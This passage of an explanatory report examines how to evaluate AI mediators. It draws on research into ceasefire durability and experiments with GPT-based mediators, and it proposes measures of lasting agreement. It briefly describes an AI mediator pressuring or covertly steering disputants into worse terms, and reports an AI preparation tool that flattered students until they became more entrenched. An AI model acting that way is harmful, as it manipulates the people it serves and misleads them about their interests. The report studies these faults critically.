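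Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, instead used matching to compare the most similar ceasefires with and without outside pressure, from a sample that began between 1914 and 2001. Diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. These results held after matching.

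They also suggest that "pressure" is too broad a category. One possible explanation is that diplomatic pressure is easy to apply and abandon, so the parties don't expect it to last. As with court cases, though, matching can't account for how much each side wants the conflict to end.

Experiments can avoid the problem. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) combined the crisis database with experiments on people. But a simulated crisis ends with the session, so such experiments can't show whether a peace would last for years.

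### A disagreement about the same evidence

Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, re-examined the published evidence on interstate crises and found instead that manipulative mediation was associated with substantially more stability than no mediation. This advantage weakened and was no longer statistically significant after several years. Mediation without manipulation had no apparent relationship with stability, which conflicts with the earlier finding that facilitation reduces tension most.

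Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The *hazard rate* is the chance that peace breaks down in a given year, if it has lasted until then. The *survival function* is the share of all the original agreements that are still holding. To get from one to the other, multiply together each year's chance of not breaking down:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Suppose that peace after strong pressure has a 2% chance of failing in the first year, 5% in the second, 10% in the third and 14% a year after that. Without a mediator, the chance is 10% every year. These numbers are invented, but they show how both sides could have a point:

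| Year | Chance of failing that year: pressure / no mediator | Still at peace at the end of the year: pressure / no mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% / 10% | 98% / 90% |
| 3 | 10% / 10% | 84% / 73% |
| 5 | 14% / 10% | 62% / 59% |
| 7 | 14% / 10% | 46% / 48% |

In year 5, the surviving agreements reached under pressure are more likely to fail than the other surviving agreements, as the theory of fading pressure predicts. Yet a larger share of the agreements reached under pressure still holds, because so few of them failed early. Someone deciding whether to send a powerful mediator would mostly want the survival figures, while someone testing why agreements fail would also want the hazard rates.

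In a reply titled *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepts that survival functions make the policy trade-offs clearer and that lighter mediation does less for stability than the original analysis suggested. But Beardsley maintains that hazard rates are needed to test the theory and that almost all of the original predictions still hold.

The exchange leaves good evidence that the benefits of pressure shrink over time. There is much weaker evidence that a pressured agreement is worse than no mediation at all, or that a gentle mediator will bring a more lasting peace.

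### Settlement and resolution

An agreement can also last for years without ending the conflict. Druckman's *Settlements and Resolutions* (2002) builds on Kressel and colleagues' divorce study, which contrasts investigating the sources of a conflict with concentrating on settling. A settlement stops the immediate dispute on terms both sides can accept for now, while a resolution deals with the reasons for the dispute, so the parties have less cause to start it again.

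Druckman looked for this difference in laboratory experiments, case studies and larger comparisons of negotiations. One comparison was between the conflicts in Karabakh and Mozambique. A 1994 ceasefire stopped the first war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Karabakh but did not settle who would govern the region, and full-scale war returned in 2020. An evaluator checking five or even 20 years after the ceasefire would have found it in place but the causes of the war unresolved.

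Some disputes need only a settlement, even if the wider conflict is never resolved. A tenant who has moved out can take the £300 and never speak to the landlord again. But neighbours who agree that the music stops at 11 p.m. may still be ready to fight about the next thing, and asking them only whether the music stops on time would miss that.

### What kinds of pressure an AI mediator can apply

An AI mediator usually has no aid or air power to use as leverage, but it can set a deadline, repeat a proposal until someone gives in, or persuade people that the terms are better than they are. It can also steer them without obvious pressure, as may have happened in Google DeepMind's charity experiment.

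These kinds of pressure could fade much faster than foreign aid. Suppose a tenant expects to win £600 in court and puts the time and fees at £200, so any settlement below £400 is worse than going to court. The AI mediator proposes £300 and warns that the offer expires in an hour. The tenant panics and accepts, but by the next morning the deadline has passed and £300 looks like a mistake. The effect of persuasion may last longer, but the experiments on AI persuaders suggest that most of it also wears off.

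Diplomatic pressure had the worst record of the types of pressure in Pechenkina's study, and it is the most similar to what a chatbot can apply. The comparison is loose, since a diplomat speaks for a government that might later take action. But an AI mediator can also have a powerful organisation behind it. If an online marketplace ran the mediator and could freeze a seller's account, the seller would have good reason to treat the mediator's suggestions as threats.

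Peace Science Digest, summarising a study of civil wars, contrasts leverage from rewards and threats with "credibility leverage", which comes from information, knowledge of the conflict and a perceived commitment to the peace process. An AI mediator that had read every document in a case might have some credibility leverage.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show that a mediator who can only make recommendations can be as effective as an arbitrator who can impose them. The mediator does this by hearing each side in confidence and limiting what its recommendations reveal, for instance by not letting a strong side learn that its opponent is weak. An AI system that talks to each party privately could in principle do the same, though the proof doesn't show that any existing system does.

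The analogy with war fails once the parties have signed. A country that regrets a peace agreement can start fighting again, but a tenant who regrets taking £300 may be bound by a contract, so the agreement could last for years anyway. A landlord who gave in to pressure can still fail to pay. Pressure on the person who owes money should therefore show up as poor compliance, while pressure on the person who is owed it may show up only as regret, which court files don't record.

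Military strength can also change quickly after a ceasefire, whereas the tenant's legal claim will probably be about as strong next month as it is today. A change in one side's prospects is therefore less likely to make a deposit agreement fail. The humanitarian case for pressure doesn't apply either, because lives don't depend on how quickly a landlord and tenant agree.

*It ain't over 'til it's over*, a paper from the HD Centre, a Swiss organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, notes a common criticism that mediators get a deal and then leave others to carry it out. An AI mediator could stay available after a deal at little cost. It could also give both parties 48 hours to withdraw after accepting, with no reminders or arguments during that time. If many more people withdrew after using a version of the mediator that set a deadline for agreeing than after using one that didn't, the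 provider would know that some of the extra agreements had depended on the pressure.

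## What AI mediators do when their messages are coded the same way

Nobody appears to have applied the Maryland observers' categories to an AI mediator. Two experiments from 2026 allow a rough comparison, because the researchers sorted messages by type for both an AI and human mediators doing the same task. One AI mediated a dispute over an online purchase, and the other prepared people for a negotiation with their roommates.

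### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In Hale and Gratch's scenario, a buyer orders a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund (full, partial or none), whether each review stays up, and who apologises.

All 164 disputants in the experiment played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. In earlier disputes with this scenario, impasses typically happened when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger. Many human buyers never got angry, so using an AI buyer gave the mediators more to do.

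Each seller had an AI mediator, a human one or none. The human mediators were 50 untrained people from a crowdsourcing platform. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. Human and AI mediators had nearly the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in if they became hostile, got stuck, misunderstood each other or made unreasonable demands. The mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which real mediators have to find out for themselves. Sellers learned only afterwards which of the other participants were AI, so the results don't show how people treat a mediator they know to be software.

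The impasse rate did not differ significantly by type of mediator, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference. The clearest result was on emotion. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message from 0 to 1, and the researchers added the scores for anger, fear and sadness to measure negative emotion. Sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after, but did not change significantly around the human mediators' messages.

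People often calm down after a heated moment without help. To account for this, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes that had no mediator. Sellers did not calm down significantly at those points, so the AI's messages probably did have an effect. The emotion ratings are less reliable, correlating with people's ratings at .58 for anger but only .10 for sadness and .03 for fear. The score is therefore at best a rough measure of anger.

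### How the researchers measured joint gains

Joint gains are the value both sides obtain by trading issues they care about less for issues they care about more. To measure them, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among the four issues. A side's score for a deal is then:

score = sum over the issues of (points given to the issue × level achieved)

The level is 1 if that side gets what it wants on the issue, 0 if it doesn't, and 0.5 for a partial refund. Joint points are the buyer's score plus the seller's. If either side walks away, both score 0.

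Some disputes leave more room for trades than others. The researchers measured this room, called integrative potential, by comparing the two sides' lists of points, *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

Here b · s means multiplying the two sides' points on each issue and adding up the results. The length |b| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points. IP is 0 when both sides have the same priorities and 1 when they care about entirely different issues.

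The buyer always had the points shown below. The two sellers are invented:

| Issue | Buyer | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 57 | 10 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 14 | 70 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 13 | 10 |

Seller A has the buyer's priorities, so IP is 0. For Seller B:

IP = 1 − (57×10 + 16×10 + 14×70 + 13×10) / (62.2 × 72.1) = 1 − 1,840 / 4,486 ≈ 0.59

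If the buyer gets a full refund, both reviews come down and both sides apologise, the buyer scores 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 and Seller B scores 70 + 10 = 80, for a joint total of 166. Seller A would score only 27 from the same deal, for a total of 113, and no deal with Seller A could total more. If the buyer and Seller B instead split the refund, leave both reviews up and refuse to apologise, they get 42.5 and 15 points, about a third of the 166 available. A mediator can therefore help Seller B a lot by noticing that the review matters more to them than the money.

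The AI mediator's advantage over human mediators in joint points was larger when IP was higher, but this result was only marginally significant (p = .056). The same pattern was significant for sellers' own points (p = .04) but not for buyers' (p = .16). The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether either kind of mediator was better than none.

Scoring a walkaway as 0 also means that joint points partly measure the settlement rate again. If every deal in the experiment had been worth 110 points, the AI's disputes would still have averaged 58 points and the human mediators' 46, because more of the AI's disputes settled. Comparing only the deals would avoid this, but it would introduce a selection effect, since different kinds of dispute may have settled under each mediator. Reporting both the average across all disputes and the average across deals would be best.

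Many disputes may also have left little room for trades. On average, sellers gave the most points to avoiding a refund, which was also the buyer's main concern. A seller with the average points would have an IP of only about 0.08. Sellers' priorities were also not very stable. Their rankings before and after the dispute correlated at only .58.

### What the AI and human mediators wrote

The AI and human mediators stepped in about equally often, 7.1 and 6.2 times per dispute, but they wrote different things. The AI suggested a trade-off after 38% of messages from the buyer or seller, and the human mediators did so after 7%, even though they could earn a larger bonus by creating joint gains.

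The true gap in concrete proposals may be even wider. In one message, the AI summed up what each side wanted and asked whether they would accept either a return for a full refund, with the buyer paying for shipping, or a partial refund, with the buyer keeping the jersey. The paper's examples of human trade-off suggestions include a remark that both sides would have to make some compromises, with no specific trade proposed.

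However, a language model coded the messages, and Hale and Gratch report checking its emotion ratings against people's but don't report checking its trade-off labels. The AI's messages fitted an average of 3.1 categories each, compared with 1.1 for the human mediators' messages. The AI did more of nearly everything the researchers counted, including active listening and asking for clarification, so its many trade-off suggestions partly reflect how much it put into each message.

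An earlier comparison suggests that models are better at wording a message than at choosing what kind of message to send. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), evaluators rated the models' choice of the kind of message as equal to or better than people's in 62% of cases, and the models' wording as equal or better in 84%.

Good wording doesn't always lead to a deal. In one of Hale and Gratch's disputes, a human mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and both sides agreed to that part. They then argued about an apology, the seller said they didn't negotiate with customers like this, and the buyer walked away.

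*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 98 disputes over a jersey in which people played both sides and the mediator. GPT-4o later read each conversation without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have stepped in. Impasses occurred in 11% of the half of disputes where the human mediator's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, compared with 29% of the other half.

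The link between close matches and settlement is weaker evidence for AI mediation than it seems. When a conversation is friendly, the human mediator and the model both stay quiet, which counts as a close match, and friendly conversations tend to settle. The same researchers had found that GPT-4 judged intervention much less necessary in disputes that later settled. A second measure partly avoids this problem because it covers only disputes where the mediator stepped in and compares the purpose of the messages. Closer matches on this measure were also associated with fewer impasses. But no party in the study received a message from an AI mediator.

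### Preparing one party for a negotiation

A trade requires each side to have something it can do without. Mediators can help people work out what that is before they meet, but many don't. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive discussions before the session in civil cases and 61% did in family cases.

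Bergen and Kraus built an AI system to do this job and compared it with professional mediators, who set a higher standard than the paid novices in the jersey experiment. Each of 38 students spent eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional, preparing for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. The students never negotiated with anyone, so the study can't show whether the preparation leads to better agreements.

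The system used GPT-4o in four roles. One copy estimated what the student wanted and felt, another wrote the messages, a third approved or rejected each message before the student saw it, and a fourth wrote a report for a human mediator. The first copy's estimates of students' preferences had an average error about a third smaller than that of the professionals' estimates.

The messages were a bigger problem. Many affirmed the student, for instance by calling a preference reasonable, and students often commented that the AI was "too positive". Bergen and Kraus then told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently, and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. Another 22 students used this version.

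| | Original AI | Professional mediators | Revised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Messages with affirming content | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Trust in the mediator, before and after (1–5) | 2.80, 3.47 | 3.09, 3.73 | 3.00, 3.41 |
| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone, before and after (1–5) | 3.27, 4.07 | 3.18, 3.91 | 3.68, 4.09 |
| Average change in how important the issues seemed (1–5) | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |

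The original AI did about as well as the professionals on trust and confidence. But students who talked to it came away thinking the issues were slightly more important, while those who talked to a professional came away thinking they were less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the students who talked to the AI had become more entrenched. Making people more entrenched would be a serious fault in a mediator, because people who think every issue matters more have less to trade.

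The evidence that affirmation caused the entrenchment is weak. The AI and the professionals differed in many other ways, the groups were small, and the paper gives no significance test for the change in importance. The revised version clearly affirmed less, but without importance ratings for its users we don't know whether they became more flexible.

Lawyers report similar problems. According to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, they find that clients who consult AI form unrealistic expectations about their claims, which makes cases harder to settle. These are impressions of how clients use AI in general, not measurements of an AI mediator.

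A developer who relies on trust ratings might never fix the problem. Trust rose by 0.67 points among users of the original version and by 0.41 points among users of the revised one, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. With so few students, the difference between the versions could be due to chance, but a developer choosing by these ratings would have kept the original, which affirmed people twice as often.

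Checking messages one at a time didn't solve the problem either. The original checker rejected only 2.6% of them, because any single compliment looks harmless. An evaluator should count affirmations over a whole conversation.

### Studies of newer models

Both experiments used older models (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the versions of GPT-5 from August 2025), so a current model given the same instructions might suggest fewer trade-offs or affirm people less. No study appears to have coded a newer model's messages as it mediated a dispute between two people.

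*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests newer AI mediators on scenarios from real conflicts in eight domains. Its automatic scoring agrees well with experts (0.82), but the disputants are simulated. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 414 real people in 138 groups, and the researchers coded all 3,655 of their messages by hand. However, these groups were choosing between candidates rather than settling a dispute, and the codes covered what the people wrote. Researchers could code disputants' messages in the same way to find out whether an AI mediator leads them to do more joint problem solving.

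In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students worked through a scripted disagreement mediated by an AI called Spritz. They felt it softened the disagreement and made conceding easier. But the more actively they imagined such a mediator guiding a team, the more they questioned its neutrality. None of the students had a real conflict, so the study is more useful for raising questions than for answering them.

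### Matching the messages to the Maryland categories

The closest matches between these systems and the Maryland categories are these:

| System | Eliciting | Offering | Reflecting | Caucus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey mediator | Sums up what each side wants and asks for reactions | Proposes packages at many openings | Some active listening | None |
| Roommate preparation | Asks about preferences and priorities | Gives advice and affirms | Asks about emotions | The whole conversation |
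| Habermas Machine | Asks for critiques and revises | Writes every statement | Restates opinions | The whole process |

The jersey mediator looks most like an offering mediator. Hale and Gratch similarly suggest that language models may naturally tend towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions. Their instructions encouraged agreements that benefited both sides but didn't tell the AI to propose any terms.

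The Maryland observers had a separate code for suggestions phrased as questions, and the AI's proposals often took this form. Such questions made up only 1% to 2% of the human mediators' behaviour and didn't count strongly towards eliciting, reflecting or offering. The Maryland results therefore provide little evidence about a mediator who keeps asking "Would you both accept this?"

The Administrative Office of the Courts codes affirming someone differently from reflecting, though the two can sound alike. "It sounds like you felt hurt" counts as addressing emotions, while "Yeah, you're right" counts as supporting one side. Praise for both sides counts as the mediator's opinion. Opinions raised a mediator's score for offering and lowered the score for reflecting. An AI that praises its users a lot may therefore seem empathetic to them but score low on reflecting.

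Wissler's review, however, counts praising the parties among the behaviours with more potential for good than harm. The effect may depend on who hears the praise. When a mediator praises two people in the same room, each also hears the other being praised, whereas a student alone with a chatbot hears only that their own position is reasonable.

In Maryland, eliciting meant asking the parties for *solutions*, and this was the behaviour that went with fewer enforcement actions. Mediators who asked more open-ended questions about other things scored lower on it. The preparation system was instructed to ask questions and not to offer solutions, but that alone doesn't make it a strong eliciting mediator. "How important are quiet hours to you?" is a sensible question, but it doesn't ask for a solution.

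The system also did more than ask questions. In the paper's sample exchange, a student worries that the roommates will think the student is avoiding work, and the AI advises raising the concern openly. This advice is about how to negotiate, not what to agree on, but it is still the mediator's idea. Coding an AI mediator's messages is a more reliable way to find out what it does than reading its instructions.

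### Whether the Habermas Machine elicits or offers

The Habermas Machine writes the group's statement itself and chooses which of its 16 drafts the members see. If a human mediator listened to five people for five minutes each and then returned with a finished text, most observers would call that offering.

The case for coding the machine's messages as eliciting comes from how the Maryland researchers built their score. Each behaviour has a loading, from −1 to 1, that shows how strongly it counts towards the score. Summarising the parties' solutions has the highest loading (.79), followed by asking for solutions (.64) and asking for reactions to them (.50). What the machine does is close to what a good eliciting mediator does, except that the writing is automatic. It collects people's views, combines them into a text, asks for critiques and revises the text in response.

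Whether the machine has summarised a solution or offered one depends on who supplied the content. If three members want free childcare for low earners and the statement proposes that, the machine has summarised their solution, but if the statement adds an income limit that nobody mentioned, the machine has offered one of its own. Observers could mark each proposal in a statement as coming from a member or from the machine, and report the machine's share. They could report first and revised statements separately, since members can use their critiques to replace the machine's proposals with their own.

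Present evidence suggests that the first statement is closer to offering and the critique round is closer to eliciting. Without critiques, the process would be quicker and might still get high endorsement, but it would lose the step that most resembles the behaviour linked with lasting agreement.

### What this predicts about durability

If the Maryland results carried over to AI, people who settled with the jersey mediator would be less satisfied months later than people whose mediator had asked them for solutions. The prediction for enforcement actions is less clear, because offering had no detectable link with them. Systems that talk to each party privately, such as Adri, would lead to more enforcement actions, and their users would feel less able to talk to the other party months later. Joint gains wouldn't necessarily help agreements last, since in Buffalo, agreements that achieved the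 parties' goals lasted no better than others.

There are good reasons to doubt these predictions. The Maryland sessions and all 47 studies in Wissler's review involved human mediators meeting people in person. Several likely explanations for the Maryland results may not apply to software.

A human mediator's proposal may fail because the mediator doesn't know enough about the parties' lives. The jersey mediator had the exact number of points each side gave to each issue. A real system could learn some of this by asking each party privately, and Bergen and Kraus's results suggest that a model can infer preferences well. Its proposals might then suit the parties better than a human mediator's, although a list of priorities wouldn't show that a tenant is about to lose their job.

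The private conversations differ even more. Human mediators often hold caucuses because a dispute is hostile, but Adri talks to everyone privately, however well they get on. If hostility explains why cases with more caucusing went back to court, the prediction about Adri fails, but it may hold if the harm comes from never hearing the other person explain themselves.

AI mediators could also do worse than the human results suggest. The students who used Spritz found it easier to concede, which could lead to more agreements but also more regret later. A party who believes software is neutral may accept a poor proposal that they would question if it came from a person.

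### An experiment to test the prediction

The earlier proposal to compare a version that asks for solutions with one that makes a proposal could test private conversations at the same time. A court or provider would use real disputes about money and follow these steps:

1. Randomly assign each dispute to one of four versions of the same model. The model either asks both parties for solutions first or proposes terms first, and it does so either in a shared chat or in separate private ones.
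2. Assign some further disputes to human mediators who ask for solutions first, using the same shared chat.
3. Have two people code the messages with the Maryland categories, without knowing which version wrote them. They should split long messages into parts, because a single AI message can summarise, propose and ask for a reaction.
4. Ask both parties four months later whether the outcome is working, and check the court files after a year.

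The human mediators in step 2 help separate the effect of chat from the effect of AI. If their agreements last no longer than the AI's, but both are shorter-lived than agreements from similar cases mediated in person, the cause is more likely to be chat than AI.

Testing both questions together takes little extra effort. The earlier proposal needed about 326 agreements from each of two versions, or 652 in total. Every agreement counts towards both comparisons, so the same 652 are enough to compare asking with proposing and shared with private chat. If half the disputes settle, the provider needs about 1,300 disputes, plus those for the human mediators. Testing whether proposing does more harm in a private chat than in a shared one would take about four times as many disputes, assuming a difference of the same size.

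The provider will probably have replaced the model by the time the court files are a year old, but the coded messages make the results useful for longer. If the new model's messages contain questions, proposals and affirmations about as often as the old one's in a sample of cases, the old results are a reasonable guide until new ones arrive. If the rate of suggesting trade-offs falls from 38% of openings to 10%, the provider should treat the new model as a different mediator and start again.

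## Putting the measures together in one evaluation

A court or company choosing between two AI mediators needs a short list of measures and a rule for what to do when they disagree. These eight cover most of what mediation researchers have found useful:

| Measure | When | From whom | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Right after the proposal | Every party | Whether people like the text | Vague or flattering proposals score well |
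| Settlement rate | On a cut-off date set in advance | The provider's records of all disputes | How many disputes end in agreement | Pressure and easy cases raise it |
| Procedural justice | Before the proposal and after the final vote | Every party, including those who don't settle | Whether people felt heard and free to refuse | People who settle tend to rate everything higher |
| Coded behaviour | Any time after the session | Two coders who read the transcript without knowing the outcome | What the mediator did | Its link with lasting agreement comes from human mediators and may not be causal |
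| Compliance | After each deadline | Payment records, or both parties | Whether people did what they promised | Small, easy promises score well |
| New problems | After three months and a year | Both parties | Whether the wider conflict stayed settled | The parties may simply have stopped dealing with each other |
| Return to court | After a year | Court files | Whether anyone needed a judge's help | People who give up look like successes |
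| Relationship | Before the session, then after three months and a year | Both parties, separately | Whether they can deal with each other again | It matters little between strangers |

Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, describes a similar list of criteria, which a coalition of governments, international organisations and NGOs is developing for justice services. That list also includes the parties' fees, time, stress and days off work, which an evaluator can ask about, and the fairness of the terms. The parties can't always judge fairness, so someone independent should check a sample of agreements.

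Even durability needs more than one measure. About four months after their court date, 12% of the people Charkoudian and colleagues reached by telephone in Maryland said that new problems had come up with the other party. Within a year, 38% of cases were back in court. The figures cover different periods and partly different people, but an evaluator with only the telephone answers would probably have been too optimistic.

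Coded behaviour works best as a count. *ProMediate* (2025) instead scores an AI mediator's interventions from 1 to 5, for instance on how well they align the parties' perceptions. A score like this depends on an opinion about what good mediation is. Counting how often a mediator asks the parties for solutions doesn't require assuming that asking helps, so the evaluator can test whether it does by comparing the counts with what happens a year later.

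### What should outrank endorsement

Endorsing a settlement is partly a prediction about how it will turn out. A tenant who votes for a £300 settlement expects to be able to live with it, and a landlord who votes for it presumably expects to pay. Compliance, new problems and return to court show whether those expectations were right, so these measures should outrank endorsement when the results conflict.

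The measures conflict in practice. In Buffalo, success on the day of mediation did not predict success months later. Resolution Systems Institute's *Exemplary Studies* summarises a randomised trial that compared standard family mediation with two versions focused on the children. Neither version produced more settlements or more satisfied parents, but over the next two years both led to fewer motions, orders and hearings than standard mediation. An evaluator who measured only settlement and satisfaction would have found no reason to prefer them.

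Settlement, procedural justice and coded behaviour should supplement endorsement. They are available almost as quickly, and they can help explain a surprising rating. If a new version of a mediator gets better ratings and its transcripts contain twice as many compliments, the compliments are a likely explanation.

Procedural justice should also have a minimum standard, because neither a good agreement nor better compliance should make up for bullying someone. A court could require that people report no more pressure from an AI mediator than from the court's human mediators, and then compare the other results only among systems that pass.

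How much the relationship matters depends on the dispute. It may matter more to separated parents than anything else in the table, while a tenant who has moved out may not care about it at all.

The evaluator should write these priorities down before seeing any results. Otherwise, a provider with eight measures can nearly always find one on which its product came first.

### Lasting agreements per 100 disputes

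One number can combine settlement with durability:

lasting agreements per 100 disputes = 100 × settlement rate × share of agreements that hold for a year

Here is an invented example. A court randomly assigns 100 disputes to mediator A and 100 to mediator B:

| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 70 | 58 |
| Share of agreements that hold for a year | 60% | 80% |
| Lasting agreements | 42 | about 46 |
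| Broken agreements | 28 | about 12 |
| Impasses | 30 | 42 |

A is ahead by 12 agreements on the day of mediation, but B is ahead by about four a year later. A gap of four could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 disputes per mediator, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for impasse rates.

The result also depends on how much a broken agreement is worth. The formula counts it as nothing, but a landlord who stops paying after four of six instalments has still paid £200. Suppose a broken agreement is worth a fraction *v* of a lasting one. A's total is then 42 + 28*v* and B's is 46.4 + 11.6*v*, so A scores higher if *v* is more than about 0.27. If broken agreements usually leave people worse off than an impasse would have, because they lost months waiting, *v* is negative and B's lead grows. For money disputes, an evaluator can estimate *v* from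 how much people received before the payments stopped.

#### Why the count starts from all disputes

The court can't fairly compare A and B on settled disputes alone, where B leads 80% to 60%, because those percentages describe different kinds of dispute. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 similar, but it didn't make A's 70 agreements similar to B's 58. B may have failed to settle the disputes in which A's agreements later broke down.

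A third mediator, C, could exploit this by settling only the 20 easiest disputes. If 95% of those agreements hold, C has the highest durability of the three but produces only 19 lasting agreements. Measuring lasting agreements as a share of all disputes removes this advantage, because failing to settle a difficult case no longer improves the figure.

The count should start even earlier if a programme affects who takes part. Welsh (2021) argues in *But Is It Good* that courts should report at least how many cases were eligible for mediation, how many were referred, how many were mediated and how many settled, along with litigants' views on the fairness of mediation. Welsh found only two US states that published even the essential figures, including how many cases ended through mediation and similar processes. An AI provider could report how many people it invited, in how many disputes both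 parties replied, and how many disputes ended in agreement.

Barendrecht notes that compulsory mediation seems to have a slightly lower settlement rate than voluntary mediation but probably resolves more disputes overall, because many more people attend. In the English small claims service, the settlement rate per mediation fell once mediation became compulsory. But settlements then came to 24% of referred cases, compared with about 9% of all cases on the small claims track in 2019.

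Disputes that end in impasse need a follow-up too. In *What We Know (and Need to Know) About Court-Annexed Dispute Resolution*, Eisenberg (2016) calls for more research isolating the effect of taking part in mediation, whether or not the case settles. Some of A's 30 impasses may turn into deals a week later, and others may leave the parties angrier than before.

### Agreements that nobody could check

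Lasting agreements are easy to count only if the evaluator can find out what happened to all of them. Suppose, in another invented example, that a provider has 200 agreements. A year later it manages to follow up 120 and finds that the parties kept 90. That is 75% of the agreements it could check, but the other 80 might all have failed or all have held:

lowest possible share = 90 / 200 = 45%

highest possible share = (90 + 80) / 200 = 85%

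The distance between these bounds always equals the share of agreements that nobody checked, in this case 40%.

Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran used the idea for surveys in 1953 but dropped it because the results were often too cautious to be useful. Charles Manski later revived it and showed that it becomes more powerful when combined with other modest assumptions.

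The usual alternative is to assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this assumption dominant in practice but implausible for voluntary surveys. It is also hard to believe for mediation, where a landlord who has stopped paying has a good reason to ignore a message about the payments.

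The bounds work better for a yes-or-no question than for an amount. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) applies them to the value of farm animals owned by households in a Mexican anti-poverty programme. The researchers lost about 12% of the households and filled the gaps with either $0 or the highest value any remaining household reported, about $59,000. One very rich household can therefore widen the bounds greatly. An agreement can only have held or failed, so no single case can widen them in this way.

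#### How much attrition a comparison can survive

Suppose that 80% of B's checked agreements held and 60% of A's did, and that the provider lost the same share *m* of each mediator's agreements. In the worst case for B, all of B's missing agreements failed and all of A's held. B still has the better record if:

0.80 × (1 − m) > 0.60 × (1 − m) + m

This is true when *m* is less than one-sixth, or about 17%. With 40% missing, as in the example of 200 agreements, the worst case would put A well ahead. The worst case is unlikely, but a provider doesn't need to show that if it plans for fewer than one in six agreements to be missing.

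Other records can narrow the bounds. Suppose court files show enforcement actions in 20 of the 80 missing cases, and payment records show full payment in another 30. The provider then knows that at least 120 agreements held and at least 50 failed, so the range shrinks from 45–85% to 60–75%.

Extra effort to reach a few people also helps. The Maryland researchers tried each person up to five times and offered $10, and still reached only 41%. A provider could pick 20 of the 80 missing cases at random and do whatever it reasonably can to reach them, including calling in the evening or writing a letter, instead of messaging all 80 again. If half of those 20 agreements held, the best estimate is that 40 of the 80 did, which brings the total to 130 out of 200, or 65%. This estimate still has a margin of error, but it no longer depends on assuming that people who are hard to reach behave like everyone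 else.

### Counterparts for group statements

A group that endorses free childcare hasn't promised to pay for it, so an evaluator has no compliance to check. The measures below are proposed alternatives, and nobody appears to have used them on an AI mediator's statements.

#### Endorsing the statement again

The simplest proposal is to show members the winning statement again after three months and after a year, and repeat the original rating question each time. They should also see a statement that lost in the original vote, without being told which one won. If they no longer prefer the winner, the original preference was probably shallow.

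Where the group's views changed, the evaluator can calculate how much of the change lasted:

share that lasted = (later support − support before) / (support straight after − support before)

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up provides figures to try this on. More than 500 Americans discussed election rules with each other online, without a mediator writing statements for them, and answered the same questions about three months later:

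| Position | Before | Straight after | Three months later | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

The follow-up report includes only policy changes that were still significant after three months, so these shares are probably higher than usual. An evaluator should report the results for every question and subtract any change among similar people who did not take part.

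#### Defending the statement to outsiders

Members could also explain the statement to someone outside the group who disagrees with it. The evaluator would record whether the members still support it and whether they can give reasons for it, including reasons other members gave. People who endorsed the statement mainly to finish the session will probably find this difficult.

This would also expose vague statements. Suppose five people endorse "affordable childcare for families who need it". The evaluator asks each of them separately whether a family earning £60,000 would qualify. If three say yes and two say no, they agreed on the wording but not on the policy.

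Researchers could start testing for vagueness with existing data. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) already uses data from the Habermas Machine's virtual citizens' assembly. Every group discussed the same questions, and members rated their agreement with each statement and its quality. Comparing groups on the same question would show whether the more ambiguous statements got higher endorsement.

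#### Later votes and spending

The third proposal is to look at what members do. If a town holds a vote on childcare, the evaluator can ask how they voted. If there is no vote, the evaluator could give each member a small sum months later to divide among causes, including one the statement supports.

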